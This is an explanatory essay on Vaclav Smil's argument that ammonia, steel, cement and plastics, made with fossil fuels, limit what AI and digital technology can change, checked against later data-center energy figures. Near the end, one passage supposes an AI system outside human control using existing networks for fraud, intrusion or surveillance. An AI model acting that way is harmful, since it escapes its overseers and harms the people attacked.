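# Vaclav Smil's "How the World Really Works" and its case against digital and AI hype

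## Why does Smil say that civilization rests on four materials and fossil fuels?

*How the World Really Works* is a 2022 book by the Czech-Canadian scientist Vaclav Smil about the energy and materials that modern societies depend on. Smil argues that billions of people owe their food, buildings, machines and medical care to ammonia, steel, cement and plastics. He says that industry needs fossil fuels to make all four, and that nobody can change this quickly. He adds that artificial intelligence (AI) and apps will not change the situation.

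Smil left Czechoslovakia in 1969, after the Soviet invasion, and earned a doctorate in geography at Pennsylvania State University. He joined the University of Manitoba in 1972 and is now a professor emeritus there. He has written more than 40 books, most of them on energy, food and the environment.

The book has seven chapters, on energy, food production, materials, globalization, risks, the environment and the future. Smil wrote it to reduce what he calls a "comprehension deficit," meaning that most people in rich societies don't know how the things they use every day are produced. He blames urbanization and mechanization, because city dwellers rarely see farms or steelworks and few people work in them. China, for example, smelts nearly a billion tons of steel a year with less than 0.25 percent of its population.

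### Energy before and after losses

Smil uses two measures of energy. Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion losses, and useful energy is the heat, motion or light that remains afterward. A gasoline engine, for example, turns only about a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion. In the opening chapter, which the publisher reprinted as *An excerpt from Vaclav Smil's How the World Really Works* (2025), Smil prefers useful energy as the more revealing measure because machines have become so much more efficient. He estimates that people in 1800 got no more than 15 percent of the energy in their coal as useful heat or work. By 2000 the average for fuels was about 50 percent.

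Smil estimates that the yearly supply of useful energy per person rose from 0.05 gigajoules in 1800 to 2.7 in 1900, 28 in 2000 and about 34 in 2020. The 2020 figure equals the energy in about 800 kilograms of crude oil. He concludes that an average person now has nearly 700 times more useful energy than their ancestors had in 1800.

The 0.05 gigajoules behind that multiple seems to count coal and leave out wood. Smil derives the series from his estimates of fossil fuel use, and in the same chapter he says plant fuels supplied more than 98 percent of heat and light in 1800. At his own value of 16 gigajoules per ton for air-dried wood, 0.05 gigajoules is the heat in about three kilograms of it, and no household cooked and kept warm for a year on so little. If coal supplied less than 2 percent of the total, the total was at least 2.5 gigajoules, and the gain since then is nearer fourteenfold,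 assuming wood fires were about as inefficient as coal stoves. The larger multiple is better read as a measure of how far people have come to depend on fossil fuels.

Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. The Fraser Institute's *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050*, a 2024 essay by Smil, puts their share at nearly 86 percent in 1997 and about 82 percent in 2022. Wind and solar power have grown fast, but electricity makes up only about 18 percent of final energy use, so cleaner power stations leave most fossil fuel use unchanged. Smil considers the production of bulk materials an unusually hard part of the remainder to change.

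### The four pillars

Smil calls cement, steel, plastics and ammonia the "four pillars of modern civilization" because societies need them in larger quantities than any other essential inputs. He ranks ammonia first.

Ammonia matters because of nitrogen. Every living cell contains it, and crops grow poorly without enough of it. Nitrogen makes up nearly 80 percent of the air, but there its atoms are bound in pairs (N2) that only a few natural processes can split. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber, with his English assistant Robert Le Rossignol and support from the chemical company BASF, found a way to do it industrially. Nitrogen and hydrogen react under high pressure over an iron catalyst:

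N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3

Ammonia's nitrogen comes from the air, and its hydrogen comes mostly from natural gas, which is largely methane. Methane reacts with steam in the overall reaction CH4 + 2H2O → CO2 + 4H2. Natural gas is therefore a raw material as well as a fuel, since plants burn more of it to supply heat and pressure. The methane reaction alone produces nearly a ton of carbon dioxide for each ton of ammonia.

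About 80 percent of the world's ammonia goes into fertilizer, according to *Smil Discussion Group*, Delwel's slides on the chapter for a Stanford reading group. Smil calculates that without this fertilizer, farmers could not feed nearly half of today's people at current levels. Synthetic fertilizer supplies about 110 million of the 210 to 220 million tons of nitrogen reaching the world's cropland each year. He thinks farming with only manure, crop residues and rotations could support about 3 billion people on mostly plant-based diets. His estimate of nearly half therefore assumes present habits. Crops take up less than half of the nitrogen farmers apply, at least a third of food goes to waste, and meat raises the need for feed. Less waste and less meat would lower the share of people who depend on synthetic fertilizer, though Smil does not think they could bring it anywhere near zero.

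Smil's book gives world ammonia consumption in 2019 as 150 million tons, but *The Modern World Can't Exist Without These Four Ingredients*, an adaptation that TIME published in May 2022, gives annual production as 180 million. The two may well be the same quantity. Nitrogen makes up 14/17 of ammonia's mass, so 150 million tons of nitrogen corresponds to 182 million tons of ammonia. The US Geological Survey reports ammonia by its nitrogen content, and the book's figure looks like a nitrogen figure mislabeled as ammonia. Smil's *What we need to know about the pace of decarbonization* (2019) fits this reading, since it puts annual ammonia output close to 200 million tons.

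Steel begins as iron ore, which is iron bound to oxygen. To get the metal out, something has to take the oxygen away, and in a blast furnace that is carbon. The carbon comes from coke, which producers make by baking coal without air. Burning coke yields carbon monoxide, and the gas strips the ore:

Fe2O3 + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO2

Coke therefore both reduces the ore to metal and supplies heat for a process that runs at around 1,700°C, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*. By the equation, each ton of iron takes at least about 0.32 tons of carbon, however good the furnace. Steelmakers then blow oxygen through the molten iron to burn off most of the carbon it has absorbed. The world used about 1.8 billion tons of steel in 2019. Some of that came from scrap melted in electric furnaces, where there is no ore to reduce, but Smil notes that production from ore was more than twice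 as large.

Smil ranks ammonia first among the four materials because people would starve without it, but making it takes far less of the world's energy than making steel. A ton of ammonia made from natural gas takes at least 21 gigajoules. For 150 million tons that comes to about 3 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), or 3.8 if the true tonnage was 182 million. Smil's figure for steel is 34 exajoules, about eleven times the lower ammonia figure. Low-tech Magazine (2024) puts steel higher, at 39 exajoules in 2021, or 7 percent of all the energy the world used. Real ammonia plants need more than the minimum, so the true gap is smaller, though still wide. It exists almost entirely because the world makes far more steel, since an average ton of steel also takes about 20 gigajoules.

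Cement is the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete when builders add water. Producers heat ground limestone with clay or shale to at least 1,450°C in kilns, which are inclined steel cylinders 100 to 220 meters long. The usual fuels are cheap and dirty ones: coal dust, petroleum coke, heavy fuel oil. On the way to that temperature the limestone breaks down:

CaCO3 → CaO + CO2

Heating 100 tons of pure limestone (calcium carbonate) in a kiln produces 56 tons of lime and 44 tons of carbon dioxide. The limestone would release the same amount of gas if solar electricity heated the kiln, because these "process emissions" come from the chemical reaction, not from burning fuel. By Smil's count, the world consumed about 4.5 billion tons of cement in 2019. China made nearly as much cement in 2018 and 2019 together as the United States did in the twentieth century.

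Unlike with the other three materials, the fossil fuel used to make plastics becomes part of the product. Chemical plants heat hydrocarbons from oil and gas with steam to between 750 and 950°C, which breaks them into small molecules, chiefly ethylene and propylene. Other plants link these into long chains. Polyethylene is a chain of thousands of ethylene units (C2H4). Hydrocarbons also supply the heat for these steps. The carbon in the feedstock stays in the plastic until someone burns it or it breaks down. Smil puts consumption in 2019 at 370 million tons, up from about 2 million in 1950. He considers plastics hardest to do without in hospitals, which use them for tubes, catheters, blood bags and sterile packaging.

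### What the four have in common

According to Smil, other materials cannot readily replace these four, the world will need much more of them, and their mass production depends heavily on fossil fuels.

Smil argues that the four materials are hard to replace mainly because of the scale at which they are used. Manure contains too little nitrogen to replace synthetic ammonia, and there would not be enough of it even if farmers recycled it all. No other metal is as strong as steel at the same price. He limits the claim to worldwide replacement in the near future, which leaves room for partial substitution. Builders can replace some concrete with brick, stone, timber or steel, and Hatfield (2026) reports in *Cement*, a US Geological Survey summary, that fly ash and slag increasingly replace part of the cement in concrete. Ammonia has no similar range of substitutes in its main use, fertilizer,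 because plants have no substitute for nitrogen, as Brioche (2026) notes in a companion summary, *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*.

Smil argues that the growing need for these materials comes mainly from poorer countries. Africa uses less than a third as much ammonia as the European average and already imports much of its food. Its cities need sewers, roads and housing. Rich countries also have decaying concrete to repair. Moving away from fossil fuels takes large amounts of these materials too. A large wind turbine, for example, has a reinforced concrete foundation, a steel tower and plastic resin blades.

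Each of the four materials depends on fossil fuels in a different way. Carbon removes oxygen from iron ore to make steel, methane provides the hydrogen for ammonia, and plastics are made from oil and gas. Cement kilns use fuel only for heat, but the limestone in them also releases carbon dioxide. Smil therefore expects no single remedy. Hydrogen from water could in principle replace the methane used for ammonia and the carbon used for steel, but it would not prevent the emissions from limestone.

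Smil estimates that making the four materials takes about 17 percent of the world's primary energy and produces 25 percent of its carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A rough check supports the energy share. Low-tech Magazine gives world energy use in 2021 as 595 exajoules and the energy cost of plastics as 80 to 120 gigajoules a ton, which would mean 30 to 44 exajoules for the 2019 tonnage. Cement kilns need some 3 to 4 gigajoules a ton, or 14 to 18 exajoules. Adding 34 to 39 exajoules for steel and at least 3 for ammonia brings the total to between 14 and 17 percent of world energy use, which puts Smil's figure at the top of the range. His figure also appears to include hydrocarbons that are made into plastic rather than burned.

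The 25 percent share of emissions is less clear. Smil describes it as a share of emissions "originating in the combustion of fossil fuels", which, read literally, leaves out the carbon dioxide from limestone. He does not break the 25 percent down, but he puts steel at 7 to 9 percent and cement at about 8 percent, so we can test the literal reading against those figures.

Smil's wording is loose, but his 25 percent must include the carbon dioxide that limestone releases when cement is made, as well as emissions from burning fuel. His 2019 article gives fossil emissions in 2018 as 9.14 billion tons of carbon, or about 33.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide. The limestone used for 4.5 billion tons of cement releases roughly 1.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide, assuming cement is about 70 percent clinker (the product of the kiln) and clinker is about two-thirds lime. That is 5 of cement's 8 percentage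 points, which leaves 3 for fuel. If the 25 percent covered combustion alone, steel and cement would account for at most 12 points, and plastics and ammonia would have to supply the other 13. Even with a generous half a billion tons for ammonia, each ton of plastic would then cause more than ten tons of carbon dioxide, while burning a ton of polyethylene completely yields only about three. Even with the limestone counted, plastics would have to emit about six tons per ton, so 25 percent is probably on the high side.

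### Output since 2019

The latest figures give mixed support to the expectation of growth.

| Material | Smil's figure for 2019 | Latest world output |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 4.5 billion tons | 3.8 billion tons in 2025 (Hatfield) |
| Steel | 1.8 billion tons | 1.85 billion tons in 2025 (worldsteel) |
| Plastics | 370 million tons | 431 million tons in 2024 (Plastics Europe) |
| Ammonia | 150 million tons | 160 million tons of nitrogen in 2025, or about 195 million tons of ammonia (Brioche) |

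Some of these comparisons are slightly misleading because Smil rounds his figures and statisticians revise theirs. The steel industry's association, worldsteel, gives 2019 output as 1.88 billion tons in *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), so production has in fact fallen slightly since then. S&P Global (2026) reported a further fall of 0.7 percent in the first half of 2026. Plastics Europe's *Plastics the Fast Facts 2025* (2025) gives a 2019 total of 380 million tons, including recycled plastic, and growth of 13 percent since then. Almost 90 percent of the 2024 output still came from fossil feedstock. Ammonia output should be compared by nitrogen content. If the book's 150 million tons was a nitrogen figure, output has risen by about 7 percent, not the 30 percent implied by comparing 195 with 150.

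Cement is the clear exception, and most of its decline has been in China. China made about 2.2 billion tons a year in 2018 and 2019 and an estimated 1.7 billion in 2025. Outside China, volumes grew by 3.3 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global. Steel use has followed a similar pattern. Between 2021 and 2025 it fell from 954 to 796 million tons in China, but rose from 106 to 160 million in India and from 39 to 45 million in Africa. Countries that are still building need more of both materials, as Smil expected, but for now their growth is smaller than China's decline as its construction boom fades.

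## How does Smil turn this into a case against digital and AI hype?

Smil ends his chapter on materials by arguing that civilization will depend on fossil fuels until renewable sources supply all the energy used to extract and process its materials. The last line is "No AI, no apps, and no electronic messages will change that." This line concerns how people make steel, cement, ammonia and plastics, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to change almost everything else. Smil also makes a broader argument elsewhere in the book, and in a later book and essay, that the world is changing much less than admirers of digital technology believe.

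### The argument in four steps

Smil does not set out his reasoning as a list, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rich societies fed, housed and moved people before they had microchips, but they could not have done so without the four pillars.
2. Electronic devices work only because a vast system of power stations, grids and materials supports them.
3. Industries that produce billions of tons a year take decades to change.
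4. The fundamentals of life will therefore not change drastically in the next 20 to 30 years, whatever happens in software.

In the TIME adaptation, Smil writes that until the 1970s an affluent civilization provided plenty of food, good schools and health care without microchips or personal computers. Until the 1990s it also expanded its economies and connected the world by jetliner without smartphones or social media. He thinks people who admire the gains in computing overlook similar ones in farming. Two centuries ago American farmers needed 10 minutes of labor to produce a kilogram of wheat, and now they need less than two seconds. Their labor productivity has therefore risen at least 300-fold, or nearly 3 percent a year.

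Smil describes mobile phones as small devices "at the apex of an enormous pyramid," in a passage that the economist Michael Edesess quotes in Advisor Perspectives' *We're Living in a Material World*. Smil places the industry that generates, transforms and transmits electricity beneath the phones, with all the infrastructure that industry needs. Edesess adds that this infrastructure contains vastly more cement, steel and plastic than the phones do.

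Smil expects heavy industry to change slowly because of the quantities involved. No other material is available in large enough amounts to replace 4 billion tons of cement, so producers have to change how they make it, which means building new plants. Hydrogen gives an idea of how long that could take. In *Innovation with grains of salt*, a 2024 essay for the Swiss bank Pictet, Smil estimates that year's output of green hydrogen (hydrogen made by splitting water with renewable electricity) at about 0.4 million tons. Making ammonia and new steel without fossil fuels in 2050 would take nearly 150 million tons, so output would have to grow by about 26 percent a year for 26 years. At roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a typical figure for splitting water, the hydrogen would also require 7,500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 13 times what Germany generated in 2019. Companies also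 add dozens of large blast furnaces and cement kilns each year, and they will want to use them for decades.

Smil uses "the fundamentals of our lives" fairly narrowly, to mean methods of production. He predicts that the four pillars will endure, that liquid fuels will still power a major share of transport, and that farmers will still work their grain fields with tractors and combines. A country could keep all of these and still see large changes in its jobs, schools, wars or politics.

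Smil's forecast also fits poorly with his own view of forecasting. He trusts only forecasts about well-understood processes with a limited range of outcomes, especially those that look no more than a decade or so ahead. Replacing furnaces and kilns is such a process, even if 20 to 30 years is a long time to look ahead, but the effect of AI on society is not. By Smil's rule, a confident forecast that AI will change little deserves no more trust than a confident forecast of upheaval.

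### Whom Smil is arguing against

In the introduction, Smil complains about "data worshippers" who believe that flows of information will make old material necessities obsolete. He says they expect high-rise city farms to replace fields, synthetic products to replace crops, and AI to end our dependence on metals and minerals, and he calls these ideas fantasies. The prediction about AI is an extreme form of dematerialization, which can mean using less material per unit of output (relative) or less in total (absolute). Smil accepts that relative dematerialization happens, within physical limits. He names no one in the passage, and few people may hold the view as he states it.

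Smil also targets by name the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes a creed called "dataism" in his book *Homo Deus*. Miessler, in *Some thoughts on dataism*, quotes Harari's definition, which holds that the universe consists of data flows and that the value of anything depends on what it contributes to data processing. Gigliobianco (2024), in *Vaclav Smil*, an Italian review of Smil's next book, reports that Smil mocks the idea. Gigliobianco adds that data are not immaterial, since they require servers, pure silicon, undersea cables and a great deal of energy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a data economy could escape physics, but it doesn't refute dataism as Harari defines it. His definition is a claim about what has value, and a dataist could value steel and cement because computers depend on them.

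Smil complains that the "new tech crowd" takes mobile phones as the model for every other technology. In the Pictet interview *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, he applies this point to climate policy. Giving up fossil fuels means rebuilding everything from fertilizer plants to jetliners, he argues, but people imagine it will be like switching from a landline to a mobile phone.

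The last chapter of the 2022 book discusses the "singularity," the term that Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and inventor, uses for a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely rapid. Smil treats the singularity and apocalypse as opposite extremes and says the future must lie somewhere between them, which rules out very little. His case against the singularity depends instead on the slowness of heavy industry and on his view that setbacks and failures will always accompany advances.

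### What Smil wrote about AI after 2022

Smil returned briefly to AI in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), a history of inventions that disappointed or did harm. The TechSoc review mentions two pages on the subject, and the Washington Free Beacon's *Dude, Where's My Flying Car?* notes that the book came out just as ChatGPT was making headlines.

Smil's case against AI hype rests largely on failed predictions. After computers beat the best human players of chess and Go, enthusiasts expected AI to take over medical diagnosis, but in January 2022 IBM announced the sale of its Watson health business. Forecasters had promised self-driving cars everywhere by 2020, but in 2022 no car was fully self-driving. Smil concludes that progress in AI "must be measured across decades and generations" and that most of what intelligence involves remains well beyond programmed machines.

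This argument is separate from the one about materials and easier to undermine. One company's failure is little evidence about a whole field, and a judgment about what machines can do may go out of date within a few years. The material argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, since even a very capable machine would need limestone, or some substitute, to make cement.

Smil's 2024 essay combines the two arguments. He says that invention has not generally sped up over the past 150 years and that computing is the "single most important exception." Solid-state parts had replaced vacuum tubes by the mid-1950s, integrated circuits followed at the end of that decade, and microprocessors arrived in 1971. The physical basis of life has not changed in a similar way in the past 50 years. Large steam turbines still generate most electricity, steelmakers still use blast furnaces, and diesel engines still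 drive big ships. "The world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974," he writes. These machines have become steadily more efficient, however, and Smil considers those small gains the most consequential innovations of the period.

Computing is the exception for a physical reason. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice* explains that computing advances by representing numbers with ever smaller physical parts. A bit works just as well when it takes up less space, whereas a bridge still has to carry trucks. The review puts growth in computing density at about 35 percent a year over 50 years, against 1 to 2 percent for things like crop yields and transport speeds. Its totals are somewhat inconsistent, since 35 percent a year for 50 years multiplies performance about 3 million times, while the 10 billion it gives for microprocessors would take 58 percent a year. Either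 total is far larger than the 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement elsewhere.

Smil then answers two optimists. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will arrive by 2045 and that, between 2029 and 2035, people with healthy habits and new therapies will reach a point where aging no longer raises their yearly risk of death. Smil sums this up as eternal life from 2029, which overstates it, because someone with a constant yearly risk of one in a thousand would live about a thousand years on average. Kurzweil's prediction is still extraordinary, and Smil ridicules it without examining the biology.

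The other optimist is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says that AI "will save the world" and can improve everything we care about. Smil replies by listing what he would most like to see: the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development of Africa and the end of malnutrition. He asks what AI will do for such goals in five or ten years. That is a fair question for someone who says "everything," but a poor test of whether a technology matters. Steel matters, yet it has not rid the world of nuclear weapons. Smil rightly considers ammonia momentous, even though by his own figures 1 person in 11 was still malnourished in 2019, more than a century after Haber synthesized it.

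Smil also says he does not see large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, fundamentally changing society, crime or politics. He offers little support for this beyond asking whether their contribution will be personalized rejection letters and cartoons in the style of Picasso. The slowness of steelmaking can't support it, because crime and politics depend heavily on communication and persuasion. In *Invention and Innovation*, Smil himself warns that nobody can judge an invention's eventual success, or how well it will fit into society, while it is still at an early stage. That warning counts against his claim, because chatbots had been in wide use for less than two years when he wrote the essay.

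### Does the conclusion follow?

Smil makes a strong case that the four materials are indispensable, but something can be indispensable without being the source of change. In his chapter on energy, he does make a causal claim, calling growing dependence on fossil fuels the most important factor in explaining modern advances. This is plausible for the period he covers because energy supply changed so much. Useful energy per person nearly tripled between 1950 and 2000 alone, from about 10 to 28 gigajoules.

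If the world made steel in 2024 much as it did in 1974, production methods can't explain how much else changed in between. The period Smil uses to show how little changes includes one of the largest social transformations in history, the rise of China. China had no trade with the United States in 1972, by Smil's account, and by 2009 it was the world's largest exporter. Its rise depended on immense amounts of steel and cement, but China made them mostly in familiar kinds of furnace and kiln, and the decision to open its economy was political.

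He also credits microchips with part of that transformation. In the chapter on globalization, he lists them with large diesel engines, gas turbines and shipping containers as the technologies that brought globalization to its highest stage. Chips let companies handle so much information so quickly that they gained unprecedented control over their operations.

Rich countries once prospered without chips, but that doesn't show they could give them up now. The same reasoning would make plastics dispensable, since the whole world used only about 2 million tons of them in 1950. Smil instead judges plastics by asking what today's hospitals would do without them. Asking the same question about chips gives a very different answer from looking at history, because power grids, banks, ports and factories are now organized around computers. In *Invention and Innovation* Smil mentions that major carmakers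 struggled in 2022 to get enough materials and microprocessors for their production lines. A car contains around 900 kilograms of steel, but a missing chip that weighs a few grams can keep it from leaving the factory. The "pyramid" is misleading here, because its base now also depends on its apex.

Smil's own account of a solar storm shows how much people depend on electrical and electronic systems. The sun sometimes throws out billions of tons of charged material that can disturb the earth's magnetic field, and the largest known case occurred in 1859. A storm on that scale would kill nobody directly, but Smil writes that a massive one would leave people without electricity, information, transportation, card payments or cash from their banks, and that many would die as an indirect result. The steel and concrete would still be standing, but people would have lost the systems that let them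 use them.

### Which fears about AI does the argument answer?

Smil seems never to have published an assessment of the danger that people will misuse AI or lose control of it. He treats AI mainly as a source of exaggerated hopes. In the closing chapter of the 2022 book, he groups it with the singularity, at the opposite extreme from apocalypse, which leaves no obvious place for the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. His only remark about language models and crime is the sentence of doubt in the 2024 essay.

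Smil's writing on catastrophe concentrates on risks other than AI. Smil (2005), in *The Next 50 Years*, estimated the likelihood of three kinds of sudden disaster: viral pandemics, wars that transform the world, and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions. In the Pictet interview, he names nuclear weapons and environmental change when asked about feeling powerless before vast systems.

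The 2022 book's chapter on risk can't replace an assessment of AI. Smil prefers to measure risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure. For flying in 2019, he divides 292 deaths by about 10.5 billion passenger-hours. This method needs a record of past deaths, so it can't put a number on a new danger. A reader might discount fears about AI because Smil observes that people exaggerate unfamiliar risks, or take those fears more seriously because he also says that most people and governments deal badly with unlikely events that would do enormous harm.

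Still, the material argument applies to some of them. Anyone who predicts that machines will quickly cover the planet with factories, power stations or robots has to explain where the steel, cement and electricity would come from. Better engineering might shorten the work, perhaps by a lot, but people or machines would still have to mine the ore and build the plants. The same objection applies to hopes of sudden material abundance.

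Some harms require little new construction, so Smil's figures in billions of tons don't rule them out. Criminals can use AI for fraud or to break into computers over networks that companies have already built, and governments can use it over the same networks for surveillance or propaganda. An AI system outside human control could do the same. Society's dependence on electricity makes such attacks more damaging. A new virus could also cause harm without large quantities of material, because a pathogen can spread around the world from a tiny amount. Smil comes closest to discussing this kind of danger in *Invention and Innovation*, where he complains about electronic health records and notes that repeated attacks on hospitals have shown how easily hackers can extort money for restarting essential data services.

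## How has the argument held up as AI has advanced?

Smil wrote in 2022 that AI would not end civilization's dependence on fossil fuels. AI has since become a large user of energy itself, and Smil discussed this in a webinar for the Bankinter Foundation, a Spanish organization that studies innovation. The webinar probably took place in early 2026, since Manzano (2026), in *Webinar Vaclav Smil*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list on January 21. The foundation's summary, *The Energy Reality Behind AI's Big Promises*, mostly paraphrases him, so his exact words and figures are somewhat uncertain.

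### How much electricity does AI need?

AI runs in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. Smil cited forecasts that the United States would need about 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity for them by 2030, and the world about 100. One gigawatt is roughly what a city of a million people in a rich country uses. He said such estimates are reasonable for a year or two ahead and speculative after five. Computing will become more efficient, and he thinks a significant part of the forecast demand is hype.

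The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects a smaller increase. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3 percent.

The extra 465 terawatt-hours a year equals an average load of 53 gigawatts, about half of Smil's 100. Much of the gap may arise because his figure refers to capacity and the IEA's to use. Data centers fill up gradually and rarely draw all the power they have arranged for, and the IEA calculates that those generating their own electricity from gas need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they use. But if Smil meant 100 gigawatts of constant consumption, as the comparison with cities suggests, the total would be 876 terawatt-hours a year, nearly twice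 the IEA's figure.

Data centers still use little energy compared with heavy industry. They used about 1.7 exajoules of electricity in 2025, a twentieth of the 34 exajoules that Smil gives for steel. The ratio is perhaps an eighth if we count the fuel burned to generate that electricity, since power stations that burn fuel lose more than half of its energy. But data centers' electricity use is growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that it rose by 17 percent that year, while total electricity use rose by 3 percent. Use by data centers that specialize in AI rose by 50 percent.

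It is too early to say how much of the forecast demand is hype. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but people are also giving AI much bigger tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent, a program that carries out a job in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple question. The big AI companies reported that active users had tripled in a year and revenue had grown fivefold, but investors grew more cautious in late 2025 because spending was rising so fast. The IEA now considers the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely, mainly because equipment such as electrical transformers is scarce. Demand could therefore fall short of those forecasts even if AI companies have plenty of customers.

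### Where will the power come from?

Smil does not expect a quick fix from small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories and install in large numbers. None was operating commercially in the West when he spoke. The Bankinter Foundation writes that covering 50 gigawatts by 2030 would take "thousands" of 50-megawatt reactors, but the correct number is 1,000. "Thousands" would fit the worldwide figure of 100 gigawatts, which would take 2,000.

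The number of reactors needed also depends on their size. Some designs produce about 300 megawatts, so 167 of them would supply 50 gigawatts. Even so, Smil seems to be right about the timing, since nobody is likely to build 167 by 2030. Data center companies had signed or announced deals for 45 gigawatts from small reactors by the end of 2025, up from about 25 a year earlier, but the IEA expects the first projects only around 2030.

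Smil was too optimistic about gas, if the foundation reports him correctly. According to the foundation, he said companies can install gas turbines within months, but the IEA says delivery alone can take around five years, after orders jumped by 70 percent in 2025. The IEA still expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, because developers there don't want to wait for a grid connection.

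Smil concluded that without deep changes, the growth of AI will depend on burning more fossil fuel. The IEA expects a mix of energy sources, led by renewables and natural gas. Data center companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half their current consumption, although a contract for a year's supply doesn't guarantee wind or sunlight at every hour. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centers will double to around 350 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, less than a quarter of what limestone alone releases in the world's cement kilns today.

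Delays in the supply of equipment fit Smil's general view well, because even the "apex" of his pyramid depends on factories that are slow to build. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. AI companies also face a shortage of the fast memory chips their processors need, which could last until at least late 2027 because a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

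Yet the construction boom also counts against him. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. Five technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, more than the world invested in producing oil and gas. Smil's examples of slow change come mainly from industries that already have thousands of working plants and little to gain from scrapping them. AI companies, which started from a small base and expected enormous profits, built much faster.

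Smil says some of the slowness has political causes. He attributes China's speed in building nuclear plants to its authoritarian government, and says he would not want to live under such a system to build faster. Western projects have to get past regulators, courts and neighbors. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity use in 2026 will grow by 5.5 percent in China and close to 2 percent in the United States, although differences in demand explain part of that gap.

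On November 3, 2026, American voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, among other limits, and rejected thirteen measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution.

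Smil had warned of such resistance, but by then it was easy to predict because opponents had blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025. The votes are weak evidence about the country as a whole. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, and nine of the 40 results were on non-binding questions. At least 37 states had tax incentives for data centers in late 2025, so a company that loses in one town can often go to another.

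### Was Smil wrong about what AI can do?

In 2023 Smil wrote that progress in AI must be measured in decades and generations. Three years later, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI models had become so good at hacking that the US government temporarily put export controls on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release.

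These abilities are hard to reconcile with Smil's view that most of what intelligence involves lies well beyond machines, and his examples of what AI might contribute, rejection letters and imitation Picassos, now look badly chosen. The proofs don't settle his 2024 claim that language models won't fundamentally change society, crime or politics, because a society can gain many new theorems without changing much. Skill at hacking is more directly relevant to crime, but export controls are evidence of officials' fears, not of a change in crime.

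Smil seems to have softened his view by 2026. When asked in the webinar which uses of AI should get priority for energy, he put health and long-term care first, including diagnosis, hospital management and clinical trials, and reducing food system waste second. Three years earlier, he had cited the failure of IBM's health business as evidence against AI hype. He still compared AI with personal computers and the internet, which he said had brought partial transformations rather than the total ones people promised, but a partial transformation on the scale of the internet would still be very large.

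In medicine, too, a physical step can determine how fast a project moves once the AI work is finished. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has since tested it in patients. Faster software can't shorten such trials much, because doctors have to give the drug to people and see what happens to them.

### Has AI changed heavy industry?

So far there is more evidence of what AI could do for heavy industry than of what it has done. The IEA estimates that existing AI tools could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percent in energy-intensive industries such as steel and aluminum by optimizing production. The productivity studies in the same report cover writing, programming, consulting and customer support, not industrial or farm production.

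If a 10 percent cut in costs reduced energy use by the same share, steelmaking would use 3.4 exajoules less a year, about twice the electricity that data centers consumed in 2025. But this kind of optimization would not change the chemistry of iron ore and limestone, so the savings would resemble the gradual improvements that Smil already values in turbines and engines. AI might instead help chemists find new processes, but companies would then have to build the plants.

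The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules across the economy by 2035, or 3 percent of the energy that final users consume. Companies would have to adopt the tools widely, and those in the energy sector say their largest obstacle is a lack of digital skills. There are reports of gains in physical work from individual projects, though a single project is weak evidence about an industry. Reason's *AI isn't just extracting more fossil fuels—it's unlocking renewable energy too* (2026) describes a geothermal project in New Mexico that used AI to reduce the equipment it needed at the surface.

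Output figures don't show a large effect either, since the world made slightly less steel in 2025 than in 2019. But output is a weak test, because steelmakers produce what customers order, and better software in a steelworks doesn't increase demand from Chinese apartment developers.

### Could AI speed up physical production?

The strongest reply to Smil accepts that an advanced economy needs huge amounts of materials, but argues that AI could greatly speed up their production. Binder makes this case for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, because people have operated machines by remote control since the 1940s. Robots are fairly cheap to make. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an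 hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

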